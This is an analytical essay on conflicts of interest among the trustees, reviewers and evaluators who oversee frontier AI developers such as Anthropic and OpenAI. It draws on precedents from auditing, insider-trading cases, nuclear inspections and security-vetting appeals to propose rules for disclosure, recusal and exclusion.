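Past employment is the most common tie to a rival and usually the least serious. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, led alignment research there and left in 2021, about two years before Anthropic announced the trust. Reed Hastings, whom the trust elected to Anthropic's board, was a director of Facebook, now Meta, until 2019. Former employees can still be influenced by old colleagues and loyalties, but they no longer take orders from the company, and what they know about its plans goes out of date.

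Current consulting is much worse, even for a few days a month. A consultant who has read Anthropic's evidence on how to train a model can't forget it when OpenAI asks for advice on the same problem. They might keep every document secret and still steer OpenAI away from an approach they know has failed.

An overseer who sits on a rival's board has a legal duty to the rival as well as a temptation to help it. Directors must act in their company's interests, which could include warning it about a competitor's plans. The overseer would then have to breach either that duty or the confidentiality owed to the company they oversee.

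Business partners can be harder to classify. Accenture has embedded evaluators at Anthropic, and in December 2025 it announced partnerships with both Anthropic and OpenAI to help business customers use their models, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with both companies. It is unclear whether this kind of partnership counts as a "financial interest" under Anthropic's policy.

Evaluators that serve several developers, such as METR, are less dependent on any one company and can tell when a safeguard is unusually weak because they have seen the alternatives. But they may also learn something they can't use. Suppose METR learns at OpenAI that a safeguard works better than Anthropic's report claims is possible. Telling Anthropic would break METR's promise to OpenAI, but staying silent may let a mistake stand. Each developer's agreement should specify in advance what the evaluator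 can do in such a case. For example, it could allow the evaluator to say that it disagrees with a comparison without giving the reason.

### OpenAI's board

OpenAI's early directors had many ties to one another's companies and households. Holden Karnofsky joined the board in 2017 as part of a grant from Open Philanthropy, the foundation he then led. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky would have failed the test that Anthropic now uses for reviewers.

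The Amodeis launched Anthropic in 2021, and Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI's board the same year. His marriage now tied him to a rival of OpenAI, a kind of tie that Anthropic's minimum doesn't list. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, that Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of the policy that contains this test.

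Reid Hoffman co-founded Inflection AI, a chatbot developer, in early 2022 and stayed on OpenAI's board for about another year. When he left in March 2023, he wrote that doing so would avoid possible conflicts between OpenAI and the companies backed by Greylock, his venture capital firm.

The case of Shivon Zilis began while she was advising OpenAI and also working for Elon Musk's companies. When Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, OpenAI said that this would remove a potential conflict, since his car company, Tesla, was doing more work on AI. Messages in the court record of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that Zilis asked him that month whether to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI to keep information flowing, and he said yes. The exchange does not show that she passed on anything confidential, but a company would want an adviser to declare such an arrangement.

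Zilis later joined OpenAI's board, and in November 2021 she had twins with Musk. The public learned of this in July 2022, when Business Insider found a Texas court petition to change the children's names. Zilis left the board in March 2023, the same month Musk incorporated xAI, a direct competitor to OpenAI.

In all three cases, the rival company did not exist when the director joined, so even the most thorough check at appointment would have missed the conflict. OpenAI needed directors to report when they, or people close to them, started or joined an AI company, and a rule for what would happen next.

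Microsoft, a partner of OpenAI, became a rival. In November 2023 OpenAI gave Microsoft, its largest investor, an observer seat on the board, which let it attend meetings but not vote. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, saying the new board had made enough progress that the role was no longer necessary. Regulators were examining the partnership at the time. Later that month, Microsoft's annual report listed OpenAI as a competitor for the first time. Denying observers a vote does little to protect a company's secrets, because they hear much of what directors hear and generally don't owe the company the same duty of loyalty.

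### The ban on shared directors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 US antitrust law, already bars a person from being a director or board-appointed officer of two competing corporations at the same time. The government doesn't have to prove that the overlap caused harm. If the companies become competitors after the person joins, the person has a year to leave one of them.

The ban has exceptions for small companies and for small amounts of competing business, such as when competing sales are less than 2 per cent of either company's total. These exceptions matter in AI because a laboratory can be a serious rival long before it sells anything. Inflection released its chatbot in May 2023, two months after Hoffman left OpenAI, so its sales were probably too small for the ban to apply to his two roles.

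Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI and Microsoft of breaking this law. Hoffman had served on both companies' boards, and Microsoft had held the observer seat on OpenAI's. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department told the court that companies should not be able to avoid the ban by appointing an observer instead of a director. That was the agencies' view, and the law remains less certain for observers than for directors.

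The ban clearly covers outside directors, such as those on Anthropic's board. It probably doesn't cover the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who elect directors but are not directors or officers. Regulators have argued that an organisation can break the ban by placing different representatives on the boards of two competitors. That theory might apply if the trust also chose directors for a rival, but the trust doesn't do so. The ban is even less likely to cover advisers and external reviewers.

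So a person could apparently advise OpenAI and serve as an Anthropic trustee without breaking section 8. Other antitrust law would still apply if an overseer helped competitors coordinate, for example by passing plans for prices or release dates between them. But a company that wants to keep a rival's adviser from seeing its safety findings has to write its own rule.

### Disclosure, recusal, waiting or exclusion

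Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but it can backfire. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested it in a 2005 experiment. People guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Advisers whose pay depended on accurate guesses recommended about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was too high recommended about $20 if the conflict was secret and about $24 if they had to disclose it. The guessers did not discount the advice enough to offset the increase. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested that the advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

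Evaluators have reputations to protect, unlike strangers in a laboratory experiment, so the effect may be smaller in practice. Disclosure is also more useful to someone who can still refuse the evaluator than to someone who reads it at the end of a finished report. The company should therefore get the evaluator's declaration before it shares anything.

Recusal means stepping aside from one matter while keeping the role. Anthropic's freedom to split a Risk Report makes this easier, and it works well when a conflict is narrow, but not when the conflict keeps growing. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, joined Apple's board in 2006 and left meetings when directors discussed phones, because Google was developing its own phone software. By August 2009 the companies competed in so many areas that he resigned. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, said Schmidt would otherwise have had to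 miss even more of each meeting. A trustee with close ties to OpenAI would soon have the same problem at Anthropic, since the two companies compete in almost everything they do.

A waiting period suits people who have recently left a rival. Risk Reports come out every three to six months, so a one-year wait would keep someone from reviewing two to four of them. By then, much of what they knew about their old employer's unreleased models would be out of date. A longer wait would do little more to protect that employer's secrets, though it might weaken any remaining loyalty to it.

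Exclusion is the right answer when someone currently owes a rival their work or loyalty. For other ties, a milder remedy will often do:

| Tie to a rival developer | A reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Current job, board seat or paid advisory role | Exclusion |
| Job offer or negotiations under way | No access until the person turns the job down |
| Partner or close relative in a senior or research role | No access to training evidence; recusal from comparisons with that rival |
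| Job that ended within the past year | A narrow technical role under someone else's lead |
| Job that ended earlier | Disclosure |
| Evaluation work for several developers | Disclosure, and separate storage of each developer's material |

The main objection to strict rules is that people with experience at rivals are often the best reviewers. Someone who has run dangerous-capability tests at Google will know where such tests go wrong, and few people have learned this outside a frontier company. The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that experts with both testing skills and deep knowledge of a field such as biology are scarce. Miles Brundage, the auditing proposal's lead author, worked at OpenAI until 2024.

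A rough calculation shows how quickly a strict rule could use up the supply. Suppose a review involves six people, including supervisors. Each has a 10 per cent chance of a family, romantic or household tie to someone at Anthropic, and a further 15 per cent have no such tie to Anthropic but do have one to a rival. (These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the six people as independent.)

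Chance that nobody has a tie to Anthropic: 0.90⁶ ≈ 53 per cent

Chance that nobody has a tie to Anthropic or a rival: 0.75⁶ ≈ 18 per cent

An evaluator could replace some of the people with ties, but it could not easily replace its chief executive or its only expert on a subject. This is a good reason not to copy Anthropic's list and add "or any competitor" to each line. That would treat having a housemate in Google's advertising department the same as holding a seat on OpenAI's board.

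The objection is much weaker for people who still work for a rival. Their experience would be just as useful after they left, and a company can usually find someone who learned the same things there and has already left. If it can't, Brundage and colleagues sensibly suggest departing from the usual rule openly and explaining why. They also warn that a lead auditor could be a front for a conflicted subcontractor who does the real work. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings, as Illinois will, at least makes one person answerable for them.

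## Which investments and funding should disqualify?

An overseer with no ties to a rival may still own shares in the company under review, or work for a charity whose biggest donor does. Such an overseer might go easy on a model because a harsh finding would cost them money. Someone, perhaps the overseer, might also use a sensitive finding to trade shares before the public learns of it. Even an overseer with no investments could do this, since they can open a trading account in an afternoon.

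The second danger grew in November 2026, when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. Before the listing, it was hard to profit quickly from a Risk Report, because shares in a private company rarely change hands without its consent.

### Trustees' pay and holdings

Under Anthropic's filing for the listing, the special shares that its trustees use to elect directors carry no economic rights. When Ben Bernanke joined the trustees in July, Anthropic wrote that they are "compensated only for their time and service" but did not say how much they are paid. Disclosing the amount would help, because a trustee who relied on the fee might hesitate to upset the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) noted that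 groups of large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, which gives investors some leverage over trustees who own no stake in the company.

A trustee with no Anthropic equity could still own shares in companies that invest in Anthropic. Zinner (2026) reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock around the time of the listing, and that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion. Amazon also has a stake, which is capped at 12 per cent according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

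More detail on trading limits should come with Anthropic's first annual report. US securities rules require listed companies to disclose whether they have an insider trading policy and to file a copy. But the rules refer to policies for directors, officers and employees, so a company could comply with a policy that omits trustees and external reviewers.

A shareholding test also misses money that the overseer expects to earn later. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Nothing suggests that Cuéllar held a stake in the company while he was a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for an executive job has a reason to please the people who could offer it. Under American accounting rules, an auditor who starts discussing a job with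 a client must tell their firm and leave the audit until they turn the job down or stop seeking it. Anthropic could require the same of trustees and publish the date talks began.

Outside directors of listed companies, by contrast, usually get part of their pay in shares, and Nasdaq doesn't consider a director less independent just for owning shares. That view makes sense if the director's job is to protect shareholders, but a director with shares has a personal stake in whether the company delays a profitable model.

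### How a trial's safety monitor leaked its results

The Sidney Gilman case shows that an overseer can leak a market-moving finding without owning any stock. Gilman, a neurologist at the University of Michigan, chaired the safety monitoring committee for a trial of Elan and Wyeth's Alzheimer's drug bapineuzumab. He also gave paid advice to investors through Gerson Lehrman Group, an "expert network" that arranges calls between specialists and investment firms.

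Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at a division of the hedge fund SAC Capital, wanted to know whether the drug would work. From 2006 he booked about 43 consultations with Gilman at around $1,000 an hour. The two became friendly, and Gilman later testified that Martoma reminded him of his eldest son. During these calls Gilman began giving him confidential information about side effects. SAC built a position in Elan and Wyeth worth about $700 million.

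In mid-July 2008 the drug companies chose Gilman to present the trial's final results at a conference, so he saw for the first time that the drug had worked less well than hoped. On 17 July he discussed the results with Martoma by phone for about 90 minutes. Two days later Martoma flew to Michigan, and Gilman showed him the slides. SAC began selling on 21 July and then bet that the shares would fall. Gilman gave his talk on 29 July, and by the end of the next day Elan had lost 42 per cent of its value and Wyeth 12 per cent.

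SAC made about $80 million and avoided losses of about $195 million. Martoma received a bonus of more than $9 million that year, and in 2014 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. Gilman had received about $108,000 for consulting for Martoma's firm and its affiliates, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so the hedge fund's benefit was roughly 2,500 times what it had paid him. He avoided prosecution by testifying and agreed to pay back more than $234,000, including interest and fees from Elan.

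A criminal record search, a credit report and a foreign-influence screening would all have cleared Gilman. A ban on owning the drug companies' shares wouldn't have caught him either, since prosecutors never accused him of trading. Asking him "Does anyone pay you to talk to investors?" would probably have exposed the problem, because his work for the expert network was no secret. The drug companies could then have made him stop before he joined the committee. Asking for his invoices each year would have shown dozens of sessions with one hedge fund, but not the two worst conversations. Gilman didn't bill for those, and he testified that doing so would have been like confessing.

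The companies could also have limited the damage by asking someone else to present the results, or by giving Gilman the data a day before the conference instead of about two weeks before. An AI company could likewise shorten the time between showing reviewers a finding and publishing what it intends to make public.

AI evaluators are obvious recruits for expert networks because they know how models from several developers compare, which many investors would pay to learn. None of the conflict rules for AI reviewers discussed so far specifically forbids consulting for them. An AI company should ban its overseers from this work for as long as they have access, even if the calls are supposed to cover only public information, as Gilman's were.

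### A promise not to trade

Under US law, people commit insider trading if they breach a duty of trust by trading on important information that the public doesn't have, or by passing it to someone else for a personal benefit. An overseer who has signed a confidentiality agreement usually owes such a duty, but there is some doubt about how far it goes. In 2009 a federal judge in Texas dismissed the SEC's case against the investor Mark Cuban, ruling that a promise to keep a secret is not automatically a promise not to trade on it. An appeals court revived the case without settling the question, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013. To remove the doubt, Anthropic should add a sentence to its reviewers' confidentiality agreements in which they explicitly promise not to trade on what they learn.

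The promise should also cover other companies' shares. In 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy it. Within minutes he bought options in Incyte, a similar company whose share price was likely to rise on the news. A California jury found him liable for insider trading in 2024, partly because Medivation's policy had barred employees from using its secrets to trade in other listed companies. AI findings could tempt people in the same way. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day in January 2025, after investors noticed a cheap model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A reviewer who had seen a comparable result early could have profited without trading the developer's own shares. Reviewers could also use prediction markets to bet on which company will have the best model or when it will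 release one.

Reviewers also know what they are about to publish. Short sellers may normally bet against a company and then publish a critical opinion of it, but a reviewer whose criticism rests on confidential evidence can't safely do this, and neither can a colleague who has read the draft.

People who already own shares must sell them before they see any unpublished information, because selling afterwards could be insider trading. It is simpler for trustees to own none of the shares than to trade only in a short window after each set of quarterly results, as directors of listed companies often can. Anthropic briefs its trustees regularly, so they would rarely be free of unpublished information.

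### Sorting ties by how direct they are

Company auditors have dealt with these questions for decades, under precise SEC rules that cover the audit team, everyone above it in the chain of command, and their spouses and dependants. The third column adapts these rules to AI overseers.

| Tie, from more to less direct | What US auditors may have | A reasonable rule for overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Shares or options, including a spouse's | None, whatever the value | Sell before getting access |
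| Equity kept from a former job | None | Sell first, or wait until a sale is possible |
| Stake in a venture fund that owns the developer's shares | Only an amount too small to be material | Declare; exclude if it is a large part of the person's wealth |
| Shares in a company that owns part of the developer | Usually allowed, unless that company has significant influence over the client | Declare, with a cap |
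| Diversified index fund | Up to 5 per cent of the fund | Ignore |
| Salary from an employer whose donors own the developer's shares | No close equivalent | Declare; look at how much the employer depends on the donor |
| Fees for the evaluation | Fixed fees, but none that depend on the result | Agree the fee before work starts |

Auditors who inherit a client's shares have 30 days to sell them. An AI company could give overseers the same 30 days if they receive no new information before selling and a lawyer approves the sale.

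Equity from a former job can be hard to give up. When a company goes public, current and former staff often have to wait months before selling, so someone who left Anthropic last year might be unable to sell their shares. The company may also have leverage over them. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose equity they had already earned if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. A former employee in that position might have a financial reason to exaggerate their old employer's safety, but might also understate it out of resentment.

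Medical research uses money thresholds, which mostly trigger disclosure rather than exclusion. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules require doctors who test a drug to declare shares in a listed sponsor worth more than $50,000, and other payments from it totalling more than $25,000. If the sponsor is private, they must declare any shares, because their value is hard to determine. Scientists with US public health funding must tell their institution about interests above $5,000. These limits apply to the people running the research. For committees that monitor trials, as Gilman's did, FDA guidance recommends checking members for conflicts but sets no threshold, and many committees' charters are stricter than the rules for researchers.

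Now suppose that a reviewer's only investment is $300,000 in a pension fund that tracks the American stock market. Anthropic makes up 2 per cent of the fund, Amazon 4 per cent and Alphabet, Google's parent company, 5 per cent. Stakes in Anthropic account for 8 per cent of Amazon's value and 6 per cent of Alphabet's. (All these figures are invented.)

Held directly by the fund: $300,000 × 0.02 = $6,000

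Held through Amazon: $300,000 × 0.04 × 0.08 = $960

Held through Alphabet: $300,000 × 0.05 × 0.06 = $900

The reviewer therefore has $7,860 invested in Anthropic. If a harsh review cut Anthropic's value by 10 per cent, the pension would lose $786, or about a quarter of 1 per cent, less than it might lose on an ordinary bad day. The auditors' rules would allow this holding, and the public health rule also exempts funds that the researcher doesn't control. But Anthropic's ban on reviewers with a financial interest in the company, read literally, could exclude this person and almost everyone else with such a pension. The ambiguity mattered less when the company was private, but Anthropic should now exempt diversified funds explicitly.

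If the reviewer's spouse owned $40,000 of Anthropic shares, the couple would lose a further $4,000. That holding would be under the FDA's $50,000 limit but would break the auditors' rule. The auditors' rule is the better one to copy here, because selling the shares costs little and spares the company from arguing about what sum could sway someone.

The size of the pension holding doesn't show whether the reviewer might trade on the company's share price, which is the second danger. If they secretly bet $100,000 on a fall in the price, a 10 per cent drop would earn them $10,000, nearly 13 times what the pension would lose. Small holdings can be safe to ignore, but everyone should have to promise not to trade.

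### Donors and fees

Many overseers work for organisations that depend on donations, and the donors may own AI shares. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, is also a major donor to AI safety groups. Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor in Anthropic, is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving has given several million dollars for work on AI to the Center for a New American Security, the think tank that the trustee Richard Fontaine leads. This doesn't show that anyone influenced a trustee, and the donors may well want candid criticism. But describing a trustee as having "no equity" is incomplete if the trustee's employer receives such grants.

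The listing will probably create more of these ties. Kahn reported that Anthropic would put 5 per cent of its shares into a fund that can give money to charities, and Rijo reported that Dario Amodei votes the Anthropic shares held by two charities. A nonprofit that received grants from the fund or either charity would have an indirect interest in the share price. Anthropic's fund would be sensible to turn down applications from any organisation that employs a trustee or reviews the company.

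OpenAI has a larger version of the problem. Its nonprofit foundation, which controls the business and oversees safety, owns 26 per cent of it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the tax law scholar Ellen Aprill, who pointed out that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and said "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Keeping Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, off the company's board reduces the conflict but can't remove it, because the foundation's charitable funds still depend on the value of its shares in the company.

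Evaluators can avoid relying on donors by charging fees, but then they depend on the companies that pay them. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research says it asks AI companies to pay a fair market price. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It recuses anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company, and it turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

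These rules are good but have two gaps. First, Apollo's recusal rule applies to the individual, while Anthropic's test also covers the reviewer's superiors. If an Apollo manager owned Anthropic shares, keeping the manager off the project would satisfy Apollo's rule but not Anthropic's. Second, the ban on investments doesn't explicitly cover shareholders in the companies that Apollo evaluates. That could matter more now that Apollo has announced, in January 2026, that it is becoming a public benefit corporation, which can take outside investors.

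METR, by contrast, has said that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. It relies on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from several philanthropists. METR has less reason than a paid evaluator to worry about losing a customer, but companies could still withdraw the free access. It has published more detail about its staff's ties to AI companies than about when those ties require recusal.

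The international ethics code for accountants limits how much an audit firm can depend on one listed client. If a client provides more than 15 per cent of the firm's fees for two years running, another accountant has to review the audit. After five years, the firm usually has to resign. An AI evaluator would struggle to meet that standard, because it would need at least seven equal clients to keep each below 15 per cent, and there are barely that many frontier developers. Evaluators could count donations and government contracts towards the total, but a strict cap would mostly favour large consultancies with other business.

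Changing who pays the evaluator may work better than limiting how much one client can pay. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their emissions. The experiment combined several changes, so it doesn't show how much the change in payment achieved on its own. Pollution readings are also easier to check than judgments about catastrophic risk. Still, AI developers could pay into a similar pool without waiting for a law.

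### Does declaring a tie make advice worse?

Several of these rules rely on disclosure, which backfired in the coin-jar experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore. The three found similar effects in further experiments published in 2011. In 2013, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure fell when the disclosure came from a third party, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A trustee who hears about a reviewer's shares from the reviewer at the start of a meeting may feel the same pressure. A written declaration that the trustee reads alone beforehand would be better.

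Later results are more encouraging. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported in 2009 that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving the advice could pay to punish a misleading adviser. Sah found in 2019 that disclosure could also make advisers less biased where professional norms called for putting the person they advised first. Both conditions fit professional evaluators better than strangers guessing the value of coins, although both studies were experiments with modest stakes.

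In the coin-jar study, advisers couldn't get rid of their conflicts. In experiments published in 2014, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid having one. An AI company could apply this finding by telling candidates, before they accept, that it will publish their relevant holdings by name, which would lead some to sell the shares first.

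## Who should do the vetting and make the decision?

By default, overseers declare their shareholdings and foreign grants to the company they are about to judge. The company can then reject a critic on "security" grounds, and outsiders cannot tell whether that was the real reason. The company also ends up with a file of private facts about the people who supervise it. Even if it never threatens to use that file, a trustee who has told its investigator about a debt or an affair may hesitate to oppose the chief executive.

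In 2006 Patricia Dunn, who chaired Hewlett-Packard's board, wanted to find out which director was leaking board discussions to reporters. Investigators working for the company impersonated directors and journalists to get their phone records from phone companies. They identified the source as director George Keyworth, but another director resigned in protest, Dunn lost the chair, and Hewlett-Packard paid $14.5 million to settle California's civil claims. The company was entitled to investigate the leak, but it ended up spying on the directors who supervised it.

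AI companies have a good argument for keeping control. If a reviewer leaks evidence about how to train a model, the company bears most of the loss, while an outside panel that approved the reviewer would suffer only some damage to its reputation. The company also knows best what the material contains, and its security staff may know of recent attempts to recruit its employees.

But wrongly admitting a spy could be disastrous for the company, while wrongly refusing a good reviewer would do it little harm, and refusing a harsh one may save it trouble. If the company decides alone, it will probably refuse too many people. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic noted in October, so they can't refuse everyone, but they could still refuse the two or three reviewers they fear most.

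### Four ways to divide the work

Someone has to investigate, someone has to decide, someone has to keep the file, and someone should hear appeals. Here is how each arrangement would probably divide these jobs:

| Who runs the vetting | Investigates | Decides | Keeps the file | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company security staff | The staff, or a firm they hire | Head of security or another executive | The company | A more senior executive, if anyone |
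| Existing overseers | A firm the overseers hire | The overseers | The overseers' lawyer | Overseers who took no part in the decision |
| Independent firm or panel | The firm | The panel | The firm | A separate panel |
| Government | Government investigators | An agency | The agency | An agency board or a court |

Company staff would do the vetting most quickly and cheaply, but a critic they rejected would have to appeal to the boss of the person who made the decision.

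Existing overseers have more reason to want effective colleagues. But they may prefer people they already know, and few have experience judging whether a foreign tie is dangerous. A small group also leaves few people to hear appeals. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) had four members and a vacancy in October, according to Kahn, so if three of them refused a candidate, only one would be left to hear the appeal.

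The quality of an independent firm's vetting depends on its contract. USIS, a private company, carried out background investigations for the US government, which paid it for each one it finished. The Justice Department alleged that between 2008 and 2012 USIS passed off about 665,000 incomplete investigations as complete. In 2015 its parent company settled by giving up at least $30 million that the government owed it. A firm vetting AI overseers would handle far fewer cases, so it would face a different temptation. It would soon learn which answers the AI company liked, and would be tempted to give them to win repeat business.

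A government has no commercial reason to protect an AI company from criticism, but it has interests of its own. It regulates these companies, buys from them and sometimes fights with them, as the Commerce Department and Anthropic did in June over export licences. An evaluator who has criticised the administration might well prefer to take their chances with the company. (Whether a government would investigate private overseers at all is a separate question.)

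*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is the closest thing to a published division of labour for vetting evaluators. It draws on workshops with evaluators, AI companies and security specialists, and had Google's support. Under the framework, the developer and the evaluator are jointly responsible for screening personnel and vetting third parties, but only the developer approves access, on a need-to-know basis. The controls listed do not include an appeal. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert also found that access decisions were still ad hoc and that there was no shared international standard.

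Sharing the investigation is a good idea. METR already checks the people it hires, so it could certify to Anthropic that a named evaluator had passed an agreed set of checks, without handing over the file. Anthropic would then learn much less about the evaluator's private life. But METR needs its own staff to pass, so someone else should occasionally audit its checks.

### What Anthropic's trustees control

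Since April 2026, Anthropic's trustees have had to approve the external reviewers of its Risk Reports, which gives them a veto over management's choice.

This stops management from choosing a compliant reviewer over the trustees' objections, but it does much less for a critic whom management never proposes. The policy doesn't give trustees the right to propose candidates, and it doesn't require the company to tell them whom it rejected. They may still be able to find out. The lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023 that trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, although the company may withhold some, such as confidential customer information. Without any change to the policy, the trustees could ask for a list of rejected candidates, with reasons, each time the company brings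 them a name.

The veto covers only formal reviewers of Risk Reports. In October Anthropic was in early discussions about evaluation work with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models from many of Anthropic's competitors. Google and Amazon have invested in both Anthropic and Hugging Face. Trustees with no stake in Anthropic seem the right people to decide whether those ties matter. Under the policy, though, management would decide unless Hugging Face formally reviewed a Risk Report.

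The veto is also less secure than it looks, because Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trustees, without their consent. The trustees elect most of the board, so they could probably resist a change, but replacing directors is slow.

For new trustees, the roles are reversed. The sitting trustees decide, but they must consult the directors and the chief executive and consider their views. This split seems better, because the company can raise a security concern and the trustees can overrule it. But if the chief executive says only that "our security team has concerns", the trustees can't weigh those concerns without seeing the evidence behind them, and most people would reject the candidate to be safe.

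### Directors and monitors whom a government approves

When a foreign company owns an American defence contractor, the US Defense Department may require the contractor's board to include outside directors who keep the owner away from classified work. The American arm of BAE Systems, a British arms company, operates this way. The owner nominates the outside directors, who must be US citizens with no earlier ties to the business or its owner. A Defense Department agency must approve them, and they need security clearances. Under the usual form of agreement, they outnumber the owner's representatives and sit on a board committee that supervises security.

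An AI company could copy the rule on removing these directors without involving a government, by having the trustees play the department's part. Under the rule, the owner can suspend an outside director in an emergency, but can't complete the removal until it has notified the department and the department has approved a replacement. An AI company could likewise pause an embedded evaluator's access over a sudden "security concern" without going unwatched for months.

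The comparison has limits. These directors protect the government's secrets from the contractor's owner, and the government that approves them is also the contractor's customer. Their job does not include telling the public whether the contractor's products are safe.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, uses similar tools. As a condition of allowing a deal, it may require a government-approved security director or an outside monitor whom the company pays. Since 2018, federal law has required the committee to make sure such a monitor owes no fiduciary duty to the companies in the deal, meaning no legal duty to put their interests first. A vetting firm's contract should also rule out such a duty.

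Even government approval doesn't guarantee that an overseer stays in place. In 2024 the committee announced an $8.5 million penalty against a company whose majority shareholders had arranged the removal of all its independent directors, which left the security director's post empty and the company's compliance committee defunct. The government could at least impose a fine. If an AI company did the same to a private vetting panel, the panel could only complain in public or, if its contract allowed, sue.

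### Objecting to a nuclear inspector

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, and it needs a state's consent to each inspector it sends there. Under the standard agreement, the agency gives the state the inspector's name, nationality and qualifications. The state can object then or later, without giving a reason, and the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the agency's head can take the matter to its governing board. Many states have also signed an additional protocol, under which a state is taken to have accepted an inspector if it doesn't object within three months.

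States have some reason to want this right. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government.

But the right is easy to abuse. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said they made up about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. He called the move disproportionate and unprecedented, but accepted that the agreement formally allowed it. Iran blamed political pressure from the United States and European governments, which the inspectors had no control over. More than a year later, Iran had agreed only to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors.

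A company would need very few unexplained objections to get a gentler review. Suppose twelve evaluators are qualified, four of them are tough critics, and the trustees pick a team of three at random from those the company hasn't objected to. (These figures are invented.)

Chance of at least one tough critic with no objections: 1 − (8/12 × 7/11 × 6/10) ≈ 75 per cent

Chance after the company objects to two of the four: 1 − (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8) ≈ 53 per cent

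After four objections the chance is zero, even though the company would have accepted two thirds of the candidates. Each objection might look reasonable on its own, so someone has to count them. A company should be able to object to an overseer, but only in writing and with reasons. A second objection in the same review should go to the trustees automatically.

### When the objection is to someone's views

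On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, saying it couldn't function as intended.

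No background check would have helped, because James's views were public and were probably part of why Google wanted her. Google seems to have lacked a way to deal with an objection to one member. If it had published a shortlist and invited comments, it could have had the argument before making the appointments and still ended up with a council.

The employees may have been right that what someone has said about a group of people could affect how they would judge harm to that group. But that concerns whom to appoint, so the people making the appointment should debate it openly and keep it out of the security file. Once a company can count opinions as a security matter, it can treat an evaluator as a risk for having called for a pause in AI development or for thinking the last Risk Report was misleading. It would be hard to justify counting any opinion short of a stated willingness to leak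 secrets or support violence.

### Britain's appeals panel

Since 1997, Britain has had an independent panel that hears appeals from people who were refused a security clearance or lost one. According to the Cabinet Office's *Security Vetting Appeals Panel Framework Document* (2024), a senior judge chairs each appeal, usually with two lay members. Appellants must first go through their own organisation's internal appeal. The panel examines all the relevant information and sets a deadline for each stage, though arguments about what to disclose can cause delays.

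The panel holds that people should know the substance of the case against them, as far as national security and confidentiality allow. If the decision rests on material they can't see, the chair can bring in a special advocate, a lawyer who sees the secret material and argues on the person's behalf. The panel can recommend that the organisation let a refusal stand, grant or restore the clearance, or run the vetting again.

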